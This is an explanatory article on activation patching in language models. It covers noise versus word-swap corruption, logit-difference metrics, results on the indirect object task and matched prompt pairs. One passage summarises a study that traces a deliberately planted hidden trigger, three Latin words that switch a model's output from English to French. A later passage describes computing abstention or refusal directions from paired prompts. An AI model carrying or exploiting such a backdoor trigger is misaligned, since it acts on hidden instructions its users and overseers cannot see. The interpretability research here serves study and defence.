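# Controls for separating learned features from corruption artefacts in activation patching

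## Activation patching and the problem of corruption artefacts

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal state from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how, use it mostly on language models, sometimes under the names causal tracing or interchange intervention. Much of what they believe about where a model stores a fact, or which of its parts handle a piece of grammar, is based on these experiments. But patching also disturbs the network, which can change the output for reasons unrelated to the property under study.

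### What there is to patch

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from the vector and adds its output back in. Researchers call this running vector at a token position the residual stream.

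Most of the experiments below concern attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), two kinds of component inside a layer. Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, and copies information mainly from the tokens that get the most. An MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest logits are the most likely to come next.

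An activation is the vector of numbers that one component produces at one layer and token position. A feature is a property of the input that the network has learned to represent and that may affect its output, such as which landmark a prompt names. Patching replaces activations, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions about features, and this difference causes most of the difficulty in interpreting patching results.

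### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023) explain the procedure in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* with a pair of prompts about landmarks:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and favours "Paris". The experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in" and favours "Rome".
3. In the patched run, it reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with the value saved from the clean run. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

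If the third run produces "Paris", the activation evidently carried something that distinguishes the two prompts. Lincroft and colleagues show this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". When they insert the layer-20 state from the token "Tower", the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris. In a full study, the experimenter repeats the third run for every layer, position or head of interest and maps the results.

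The donor prompt is the prompt that supplies the inserted activation, here the one about the Eiffel Tower. The word "corrupted" may mislead when applied to the Colosseum prompt, since nothing is wrong with that sentence. The word better fits the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), where Meng, Bau and colleagues corrupted the run by adding random noise to the tokens that name the subject. Adding noise and swapping a word can lead to different conclusions about which parts of the same model matter.

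Patching also works in two directions. Denoising inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run, as above, to test whether it is enough to restore the clean answer. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean answer depends on the activation it replaces. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two are not symmetric, because components back one another up and interact.

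### Putting a number on the effect

Checking whether the top answer changes is a crude measure, because a component may contribute substantially to the answer without being able to change it alone. Most experimenters therefore use the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for one answer minus its raw score for a competing answer. In the example, this is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", which is positive when the model scores "Paris" higher.

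To compare effects across prompts, they rescale it so that the corrupted run counts as 0 and the clean run as 1:

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The patch has gained 4.5 of the 6 points that separate the two prompts:

(1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

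The normalised effect can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A patched run at −4 would give about −0.17, and one at 4 would give about 1.17. The effect is therefore a position on a scale whose two ends depend on the choice of prompts, not a percentage of the mechanism found, even when it looks like one.

### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence on patching comes from one grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI), in one small model, GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads across 12 layers. The task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the model does this. Across 100,000 such sentences, they measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, which the model preferred 99.3% of the time.

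A person could solve the task by listing the names, striking out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. The heads that Wang and colleagues found do roughly that:

- Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first one and pass on the signal that this name has already occurred, and where.
- S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) act at the last token of the prompt. They pick up the signal from the second "John" and steer the Name Mover Heads away from that name.
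- Name Mover Heads also act at the last token. They attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

The evidence for the copying is fairly direct. On IOI sentences, the Name Movers gave the correct name an average attention of 0.59. When Wang and colleagues simulated a Name Mover attending fully to some name, that name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The full circuit, the set of components responsible for the behaviour, has 26 heads in seven classes. One class, the Backup Name Movers, takes over when an experimenter disables the regular Name Movers. The literature labels heads by layer and number, counting from zero. The Name Movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and the S-Inhibition Heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

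IOI also shows why the logit difference is a better yardstick than the score of the right answer alone. Imagine a head that recognises that a name should come next and adds 2 to the logit of every name. Patching it changes the logit of "Mary", and an experimenter who watched only that logit would put the head in the circuit. In the logit difference it disappears:

(Mary + 2) − (John + 2) = Mary − John

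The head helps produce a sensible sentence but does not help choose between the two people. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because it excludes such heads. However, it excludes only components that raise the logits of both answers by the same amount.

### What the effect can contain

Patching an activation copies everything in it, so an effect of 0.75 is weaker evidence than it looks that the activation holds the feature under study. In their Eiffel Tower demonstration, Lincroft and colleagues also converted the layer-20 state directly into vocabulary scores, skipping the later layers. "France" scored highest and "Paris" third. Even in this textbook case, the patch seems to transfer the country along with the city, and very likely other facts about the tower that this readout would miss.

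Schematically, one can write

measured effect = feature + nuisance properties + reaction to an unnatural state

The first term is what the experimenter wants to measure. The second comes from nuisance properties, which are properties other than the feature under study that also differ between the compared inputs. The third arises because a patched run combines one activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt with everything around it from the Colosseum prompt. This can produce an off-distribution activation, one unlike any the model produces on ordinary inputs, and the later layers may process it in ways they otherwise never do.

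A corruption artefact is a change in output caused by the disturbance itself rather than by adding or removing the feature under study. The second and third terms of the equation are its two sources. The equation is only a way to keep track of the contributions, because later layers are nonlinear and the terms can amplify or cancel one another. The term to which something belongs also depends on the claim. For example, "France" is part of the feature if the claim is that the activation identifies the landmark, but a nuisance if the claim is that the activation stores the city.

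A hypothetical example shows how little can be inferred from the total. Three networks behave identically on the two landmark prompts, with logit differences of 3 and −3. In each network, the experimenter patches the last token of the landmark's name and measures a logit difference of 1.5, so the normalised effect is 0.75 in all three.

The usual conclusion is correct for the first network. The activation records which landmark the prompt names, and later layers look up the city and shift the balance by 4.5 towards Paris.

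In the second case, the activation at this position records only that the name ends in "Tower". The training text mentioned the Paris tower far more often than any other, so a later component favours Paris after any tower, again by 4.5. A donor prompt about the CN Tower in Toronto would have produced the same 0.75.

The third network contains a unit that adds 9 × max(0, *a* + *b* − 1.5) to the logit difference, where *a* is a signal from the patched position and *b* a signal from the rest of the prompt. The Eiffel Tower prompt gives *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the Colosseum prompt gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. In both cases *a* + *b* − 1.5 is −0.5, so the unit adds nothing, and deleting it would change neither of the original answers. The patched run combines *a* = 1 with *b* = 1, so the unit adds 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. If ordinary text never produces both signals together, this unit is a dormant pathway,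 meaning a route through the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive but an intervention can activate.

Even a small network can produce corruption artefacts. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a contrived example with three hidden units. When they shift an input of one class by the average difference between the two classes, the decision flips as intended. But for one of the two inputs they try, the new score comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural example of either class.

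An unnatural state can also produce an effect by damaging the model. Suppose a patch disrupts the computation so badly that the model gives every word the same score. The logit difference is then 0, and the normalised effect is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5. The patch appears to have recovered half of the behaviour, although it supplied no information about Paris. If the real feature adds a modest 1.5 to the logit difference, the normalised effect is again 0.75. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive, which arises because the logit difference can rise when the wrong answer's logit falls. They advise checking the two answers separately. In the damaged model, "Rome" has lost its lead, but "Paris" is no more likely than any other word.

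Researchers cannot directly observe the three terms in a real network. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) identify this lack of ground truth as one of the two main obstacles. They addressed it by planting dormant pathways in pretrained models, so they knew which interventions relied on those pathways. Researchers working without planted pathways have to vary the experiment and see which explanations still fit the results.

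### Which control bears on which part

Matched prompts and balanced samples control for nuisance properties. Matching means choosing two prompts that differ in the feature and in as little else as possible. For example, swapping the Eiffel Tower for the CN Tower would have exposed the second network immediately. Balancing controls for a nuisance property across a set of prompts by making it appear equally often with either answer. Neither method helps with the third network, because its two prompts could be perfectly matched.

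To reduce the risk of unnatural states, experimenters can corrupt a prompt by swapping a word instead of adding noise, which at least keeps the prompt ordinary. The same concern applies to the choice of replacement value in ablation, where an activation is replaced with a value meant to carry no information about the input. Experimenters can also check whether the patched run's activations resemble natural ones or whether later units leave their usual range. Whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation at a site, serves as a reference for methods that train a small part of the activation to produce the desired answer. If patching the trained part produces that answer more effectively than patching the whole activation, a dormant pathway is one of the first explanations to suspect.

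A control direction is a vector, often random, that the experimenter applies in the same way and at the same strength as the feature's own vector, to measure the effect of a disturbance regardless of its content. *Compared to What?* (2026) applies the same logic to prompt edits. A model may respond to any change of wording, so the effect of swapping a character's gender, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing how much the output changes after an edit that should not matter.

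It is easy to miss the requirement that a control patch be as strong as the patch being tested. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines a model that answered "yes" to a question about a medical image and leaned towards "no" when the question was reworded. Patching one internal feature recovered 28% of the shift and brought back the "yes", while patching ten randomly chosen features recovered 8% on average. The comparison rules out the idea that patching any feature would have the same effect. But the ten were chosen from features that had barely changed between the two wordings, so patching them can hardly have disturbed the activation. An arbitrary change to the activation as large as the one from the chosen feature might have recovered more than 8%. The experiment doesn't show how much more, and it reports only one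 example.

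## Corrupting the input: random noise or a swapped word

The corrupted run defines the zero point of the normalised effect, so the choice of corruption method affects every number in a patching study. The two most common methods are noise corruption and token replacement. Noise corruption adds random numbers to the key tokens' embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Token replacement swaps those tokens for similar ones, so the result is still an ordinary prompt.

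### Noise at three standard deviations

Noise corruption comes from Meng and colleagues, who called the procedure causal tracing. They wanted to find where GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) retrieves facts such as the city of the Space Needle. They collected 1,000 factual prompts that the model completes correctly, with an average probability of 27.0% on the right answer. To corrupt a prompt, they added Gaussian noise to the embedding of every token in the subject's name, with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. This lowered the average probability to 8.47% over ten random draws per prompt.

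With the noise in place, they restored one clean activation at a time. Restoring the layer-15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of the roughly 18.6 percentage points lost. When they restored ten neighbouring layers together at that token, MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

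Three standard deviations is a lot of noise. If each coordinate of an embedding varies with standard deviation σ, the noisy version has a variance of σ² + (3σ)² = 10σ², and nine tenths of that is noise. Ordinary text never produces such a vector. The rest of the prompt and the number of tokens stay the same, but the noise hides both the landmark's name and the fact that the prompt mentions a landmark at all. It also blurs the position signal that GPT-2 adds to each embedding.

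Meng and colleagues checked whether their result depended on the kind of noise. Noise at one standard deviation barely affected the model's output, which left too little damage to repair. Uniform noise and noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings had smaller effects than the original noise, but the effects were still large enough to trace. Corrupting one extra token after the subject produced a similar map. The finding was stable across several kinds of noise, but these checks can't show whether it would hold for a corruption that doesn't use noise.

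Recent papers still use this recipe, but "three standard deviations" does not always mean the same amount of noise. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) takes the standard deviation from the whole embedding matrix, while *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) takes it from the subject tokens. The damage from the noise also varies so widely between models that the second paper normalises its effects before comparing them.

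### Swapping in a similar word

The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts are an example of token replacement. Zhang and Nanda call this method symmetric token replacement and require the two prompts to have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

After the swap, both prompts still name a landmark and call for a city, so patching can reveal only components whose activations differ between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The corrupted prompt also has its own correct answer, "Rome", which provides the second term in the logit difference. A noisy prompt has no such answer, so Zhang and Nanda had to use "Rome" from the replacement prompt to score their noise runs.

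The two methods could disagree even if noise did no unintended harm. Suppose one component detects landmarks of any kind and raises the score of every city. Noise deactivates it, so restoring it makes "Paris" more probable. Swapping in another landmark leaves it equally active in both runs, so restoring it changes nothing. Neither result is wrong, because replacement detects only components that distinguish between the two landmarks, while noise also detects those that respond to any landmark.

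### The comparison on GPT-2

Zhang and Nanda compared both methods, beginning with factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They built 145 pairs of prompts of equal length, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). They used each prompt once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. They then restored MLP activations at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time.

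Corrupting the input with random noise reproduced the peak that Meng and colleagues had reported at around layer 16. With a swapped word, the peak hardly stood out. Across window sizes, it was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped word, and this gap appeared with both probability and logit difference. A component that raises the logits of all cities equally would cancel out of the logit difference, so such a component can't fully explain the gap.

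Part of the peak also comes from restoring several layers at once. In the original setting, which corrupts the input with noise and measures probability, the peak was 1.40 to 1.75 times higher than the sum of the single-layer effects, depending on the window size. Restoring single layers produced a weak peak or none with either kind of corruption. The claim that facts are stored in the middle MLPs may still be right, but the method produced much of the sharp peak that made it persuasive.

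Nobody knows the true mechanism for factual recall, so a lower peak is not clearly a better one. Results on the indirect object task can be partly checked, because Wang and colleagues had already mapped its circuit in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in 500 prompts. In one condition they replaced it with "Mary", giving "When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to", where the correct completion is "John". In the other they added noise to the same token. They then restored one attention head at a time and flagged any head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

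| Corruption | Metric | Flagged as helping | Flagged as hurting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Replacement | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
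| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

KL divergence measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from the clean run's. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are Negative Name Movers, which lower the correct name's score even when the model runs normally.

With the logit difference, the two corruptions differ on only one head, 3.0, a Duplicate Token Head that noise finds and replacement misses. They differ more with the other two metrics, where noise no longer finds the Name Mover 9.9 and the S-Inhibition Head 8.10. Every flagged head belongs to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but every row omits most of that circuit's 26 heads.

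The entry for head 0.10 is the anomaly. On clean prompts, this Duplicate Token Head helps the model by signalling the repeated name, but under noise, restoring its clean output appears to hurt performance. The effect is also negative, though smaller, when measured by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention pattern largely disappears in the noisy run, and they suspect that noise breaks it because a head in the first layer reads the noisy embedding directly. That explains why the head fails in the corrupted run, but not why restoring its normal output does harm. Perhaps the later layers cannot combine the restored repetition signal with a token that no longer resembles a name.

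### Evidence that noise breaks the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda examined the attention of the Name Movers to look for wider damage. In clean runs, these heads' attention to the correct name averaged 0.58. The pattern survived under replacement, with the names exchanged. Under noise, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

Zhang and Nanda interpret the split as a sign that noise disrupts the heads. By itself, the split is weak evidence of this. The corruption is meant to hide which name was repeated, and a model working normally without that information should also show a split between the two names.

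A repair experiment gives stronger evidence. The S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers, so restoring their clean activations should also restore the Name Movers' behaviour. Under word replacement, the normalised logit difference rose to 1.04, a complete recovery, and attention returned almost to its clean pattern. Under noise, the same repair reached only 0.49 and failed to restore the attention. Zhang and Nanda suggest that, under noise, further corrupted information reaches the Name Movers by other routes. They call the evidence tentative, but it does show that replacement supplies a baseline from which the known mechanism can recover, while noise does not.

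Noise also gave messier results on two other tasks. In one, GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Using the logit difference, replacement flagged five heads, four of which earlier studies had identified. Noise flagged only two of those four and added several unfamiliar heads, some of them apparently harmful. In the other task, a four-layer model completes a Python docstring. Noise again flagged extra heads under the logit difference, but both methods consistently flagged the two heads that move the answer to the output.

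The agreement with earlier circuits is less independent than it looks, because experiments with similar corruptions should be expected to find similar heads. In the year task, Zhang and Nanda replaced "45" with "01", the same swap that the earlier studies had used. Wang and colleagues had also replaced names to find the indirect object circuit.

### Corruption and metric interact

Replacement has its own weakness when the experimenter scores patches by the probability of the right answer. If the corruption has already pushed that probability close to zero, patching in a head that hurts performance can barely lower it further, so the head's harmful effect is hard to detect.

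Head 11.10 is a clear case. Replacing the second "John" leaves "Mary" with an average probability of 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. The average effect across heads was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, which puts the threshold for a harmful head at

0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027

Swapping the word leaves the probability of "Mary" at 0.03, and a head would have to push it down to 0.003 to be flagged. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so it went undetected even though it removed almost three quarters of the remaining probability. Noise leaves the probability at 0.13, which leaves room for the same head to cause a detectable drop.

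Zhang and Nanda then made the corruption stronger by replacing all three names with unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob […], Carol". The probability of "Mary" dropped to 0.0005, and the probability results no longer showed either Negative Name Mover. The logit difference results still showed both, because a difference between raw scores has no lower bound.

A near-zero baseline can also exaggerate effects. An earlier study of arithmetic used a score that divides the change in the right answer's probability by that probability in the corrupted run. Swapping a word usually makes that probability tiny, and Zhang and Nanda found that dividing by it produces an extremely sharp peak. Random noise leaves the probability higher, so it inflates the score much less.

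The metric can change which token looks most important. For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda calculated the ratio of the total effect at the subject's last token to the total effect at its middle tokens. Under replacement, the ratio was 4.33 when measured by probability but only 1.22 by logit difference. Under noise, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference. The emphasis on the last subject token therefore comes partly from scoring by probability.

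### A different token traces different information

Patching can detect only information that differs between the clean and corrupted runs, and the choice of token determines what differs. When the second "John" becomes "Mary", both runs still have the same opening clause with the same two names, but a different name occurs twice. Patching therefore detects the repetition signal, and it finds three of the four S-Inhibition Heads but only one of the three Name Movers.

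Zhang and Nanda also tried the reverse, leaving the second "John" alone and replacing the first "John" and "Mary" with random names. Because the names themselves now differed, patching traced their identity. With logit difference as the metric, both replacement and noise identified all three Name Movers and both Negative Name Movers, but no S-Inhibition Heads.

An experimenter who ran only one of these tests could have described half of the circuit as the whole. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several tokens where the task allows it. An undetected head may handle something that the corruption left unchanged.

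### Where noise holds up

Zhang and Nanda warn that noise could conceivably produce illusory results, but state that they do not claim their own noise results are illusory or overly inflated. Later papers sometimes overstate this by citing the comparison as proof that it does. Noise also does not always give more concentrated effects than replacement. Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on simple arithmetic. The effects were up to four times more concentrated with replacement for addition and subtraction, but nearly the same with both methods for multiplication.

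A more recent comparison finds both close agreement and one large gap. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a hidden trigger during training. The trigger, three Latin words that make up nine tokens, switches the model's output from English to French. They replaced the trigger's embeddings with either random vectors or the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of". They then restored the clean state at the last position and measured how much of the preference for French returned.

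At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two corruptions agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words. The model is still assembling the trigger at this layer, and heads in layers 4 to 7 have yet to read the trigger tokens before the last position. Kulumba and colleagues argue that random vectors at those earlier positions stop the heads from working, even when the last position has been restored. Their account of the circuit held under both corruptions, including the layers where the trigger is assembled and the MLP that produces the French output.

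They had begun the check because the noisy model produced repeated characters, code fragments and HTML tags in 6 of 10 test cases. They feared that such a baseline would be artificially far from the clean run and inflate the recovery percentages. But the median French-minus-English logit difference was −0.9 under noise and −2.4 with common words, so noise left the corrupted run closer to the clean one. At layer 3, noise also hid an effect instead of inflating one. Noise can bias a result in either direction, so an experimenter cannot just discount noisy effects by a fixed factor.

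Common words are not a perfect baseline either, since a string of nine random function words is hardly normal English. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever possible and accept noise where the tokens cannot be aligned or have no natural counterpart. Software is making these cases less common. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit discovery, can swap a named entity for another of the same type, or a word for another with the same part of speech, and then check that the token count has not changed. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) applies replacement outside ordinary language, to a model that writes mathematical formulas, by swapping one operator, such as sine, for another. Choosing well-matched prompts is a separate problem that affects every kind of replacement.

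### Models that repair a corrupted prompt

Both methods depend on the prompt staying corrupted until the experimenter restores something, but language models often recover on their own. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions without changing the correct answers, and tested five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also trained small attention-only models on number sequences such as "2, 4, 6, 8", with no corrupted examples. The main model still answered about half of the test items correctly when 40% of the positions were corrupted.

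Garg and Beck used patching to find where the damage affected the output. At layer 0 of the ten-layer model, restoring a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. By layers 3 and 4, restoring an intact position had the larger effect. In the late layers, nearly all of the effect came from the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The large pretrained models showed the same shift, at a depth that varied with the task. Because patching needs aligned tokens, they could test this in the pretrained models only for replaced and misspelled words.

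A weak effect at the corrupted token in a middle layer is therefore ambiguous. The model's answer may not depend on the information, or the model may already have moved it or rebuilt it elsewhere. The shift alone does not prove repair, because information in any language model has to reach the last position before it can affect the next word, and Meng and colleagues had also seen strong effects move there in late layers. The models still answer correctly, which is more direct evidence of repair.

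The damage a corruption does also depends on the model's training. After Garg and Beck trained the ten-layer model further on sequences with half of their positions corrupted, it reached the same accuracy with 90% corruption. The same corruption can therefore give two models very different baselines, which is a good reason to report how far performance falls in the corrupted run before interpreting any patch.

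### Noisy, blank and flipped images

Vision-language models take text and an image, which they convert into tokens. An image has no obvious word to swap, so experimenters long relied on noise. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) instead used pairs of photographs that differ in one labelled element, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. In BLIP, patching with these pairs highlighted MLPs in the middle layers, while noise highlighted only the last layer. Pairs made with an image generator gave similar results to the photographs. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that noise is unreliable, but they base this partly on earlier work on text models, which had led them to expect the middle layers.

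Another way to make a pair is to flip an image horizontally. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* for questions whose answer is "left" or "right". A mirror image contains the same objects at the same sizes, but the correct answer reverses. They kept only pairs that the model answered correctly both ways. On the seven datasets they flipped, Qwen3-VL-4B was right on 90.5% to 100% of the images, so the flips did not seem to confuse it. However, a flip also reverses any lettering and the position of every other object. It cannot be used to test object recognition, because it doesn't change what the object is. For that, Salazar and colleagues paired photographs of different objects.

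They tested whether the final token gets visual information directly from the image tokens or through the question's text tokens. They ran the model on one image and replaced its text-token states at every layer with those from a run on the counterpart image. If the text tokens carried the decisive information, the answer should match the counterpart. In recognition, the answer instead matched the actual input in all 200 pairs of synthetic shapes and in 96.7% of 61 natural pairs.

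Then they replaced the input with random pixels and inserted text-token states from a run on the original image. This time the model named the object correctly in every synthetic case and in 81.9% of the natural ones. This result alone would suggest that the model relies on the text tokens to recognize objects.

Both measurements are sound. The text tokens do contain the object's identity, but the model does not rely on them while a usable image is present. A paired image supplies a competing answer, so patching tests which source the model follows. With random pixels there is no competing answer, and patching tests what the model can do with the remaining source alone. Salazar and colleagues repeated the test with plain black and plain white images, and recovery on natural recognition was higher still, at 91.7% for both. The reversal therefore does not depend on random pixels being unusual.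 Any corruption that removes information without supplying an alternative can switch the model to a fallback route.

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added noise at three standard deviations to all visual tokens in five models, enough to reduce accuracy to chance. By restoring components one at a time, they separated those that ground an answer in the image from those that promote objects that are not there. Scaling down the second group cut hallucinations by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points. They ran this test on uncorrupted images, so the benefit is not an artefact of the noise. The division into two pathways is less certain, because they drew it from noisy runs in which the models may have been using a fallback. However, they also checked the division with a method that involves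 no patching, which measures how far each layer moves the model towards the right answer.

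## Matched prompts that differ in one property

Two inputs form a matched pair if the feature under study is the only difference between them that the model could use. A property that both inputs share cannot explain why a patch changes the output, so a good match rules out most unrelated properties as explanations. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the usual practice of changing only the information of interest and keeping the prompt's format and length. Pairs often only approximate this definition. For example, swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum changes the country, the century and the building material as well as the city.

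### One sentence, several partners

Which feature a patching experiment tests depends on the prompt paired with the original. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a model's activations on "The Colosseum is in" contain several pieces of information: the sentence is in English, it is about the Colosseum, and it states a fact about a location. Testing each piece requires a different paired prompt.

| Partner | What differs | What patching can trace |
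|---|---|---|
| "The Louvre is in" | Landmark | Which landmark it is, and the recall of its city |
| "Il Colosseo è dentro" | Language | The language of the prompt |
| "The Colosseum is so" | Kind of statement | Whether the sentence calls for a place or an opinion |

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest the Louvre and Italian prompts, and the opinion prompt is one way to vary the remaining property. Patching a head that tracks only the language would have no effect with the Louvre prompt and possibly a large effect with the Italian prompt. The Italian prompt also needs a different score. It leads to the same city as the English prompt, so the experimenter would compare the logits of "Rome" and "Roma".

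Even a one-word change can alter two properties at once. In the indirect object task, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". It also moves the right answer from second place in the opening clause to first. A head that tracks the name and a head that tracks the position would both show an effect. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, separate the two properties by also swapping the names in the opening clause:

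| Prompt | Right answer | Its position | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John | Mary | Second | None |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | First | Name and position |
| Mary and John … John | Mary | First | Position only |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | Second | Name only |

Both prompts in the position-only pair have the same answer, so the clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal, and normalising the effect would mean dividing by almost zero. But the pair allows a more specific prediction. If a patch from "Mary and John … John" into "John and Mary … John" carries only the information that the answer is the first name, the model should now answer "John". Neither prompt produces that answer without the patch, so copying the donor's answer could not explain it.

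For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) pairs a prompt with one that changes the symbol of the correct option and another that changes its content. Researchers can then use patching to study separately how the model picks an answer and how it attaches that answer to a letter. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such narrow changes for exploring a model. To confirm a complete circuit, they advise varying every property the circuit is supposed to handle.

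### Why a benchmark fixes the partner

Two teams that pair the same prompt with different corrupted prompts may measure different things. Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with the indirect object task. If the corrupted prompt contains a random new name, the model's task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, rather than simply producing the right name.

Mueller and colleagues give every prompt in the benchmark a fixed set of partner prompts. An indirect object sentence has eight, a sum has seven, and a simple multiple-choice question about an object's colour has nine. School science questions have only four, all of which change the order or labels of the options. Their wording varies too much to fit a common template, so the benchmark omits partners that change the meaning.

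To score circuits on the indirect object task, the benchmark pairs each prompt with a partner that replaces the repeated name with a third one. In one example, Nick and John visit a car dealership, and Nick then offers someone a nail. In the partner prompt, Bob makes the offer instead. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reused these fixed partners to compare eight circuit-finding methods from three teams.

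Giving each prompt a fixed partner makes scores comparable, but the scores then apply only to those partners. The sentence about Bob repeats no name, so a circuit that scores well against it accounts for the difference between a prompt with a repeated name and one without. The same circuit might score worse against a partner that repeats the other name.

*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared the circuits that a protein language model, which works with amino acids instead of words, uses to detect repeated segments under four kinds of partner prompt. The choice of partner changed the size of the circuit more than the underlying mechanism. This is reassuring, although detecting repeats may be an unusually clear-cut task.

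### Flipping one slot in a template

The simplest way to build matched pairs is to write a template and fill one slot in two ways. For each concept, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) forms two sentences about each of 100 subjects, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", which differ only in the last word. If the model processes text from left to right, every activation before that word is identical, so the difference between the two runs could reflect the word "happy" as much as the emotion. The study also uses pairs of images of the same scene, which avoid this problem because no word names the emotion.

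Researchers often use matched prompts to compute a steering vector, which they add to an activation to push the model towards a behaviour. The usual method subtracts the mean activation on one set of prompts from the mean on the other. According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), the two sets tend to differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as well as in the concept. Any of these other differences can end up in the vector.

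The risk is greater when the two sets come from different sources. Earlier work on refusal, for example, took harmful instructions from a dataset called AdvBench and harmless ones from another called Alpaca. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared such source-independent sets with slot-flipped pairs. They looked for directions that make a model decline to answer, for three different reasons:

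- The question is ambiguous. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" has more than one answer, while "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" has one.
- The model cannot know the answer. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" asks about an invented book, while its partner asks about *Pride and Prejudice*.
- The request is harmful. "Write a tutorial on how to pick a lock on a front door" becomes a request for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan.

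Kimi-K3, a language model, turned existing questions into templates and filled the slots with phrases of the opposite kind. Automatic rules and a second pass by Kimi-K3 then removed faulty pairs, leaving 1,199 of 1,200 pairs for ambiguity, 767 of 1,000 for missing knowledge and 377 of 500 for harm. Each direction was computed from 64 pairs, scaled to length 1 and added to the activations of Qwen3-4B.

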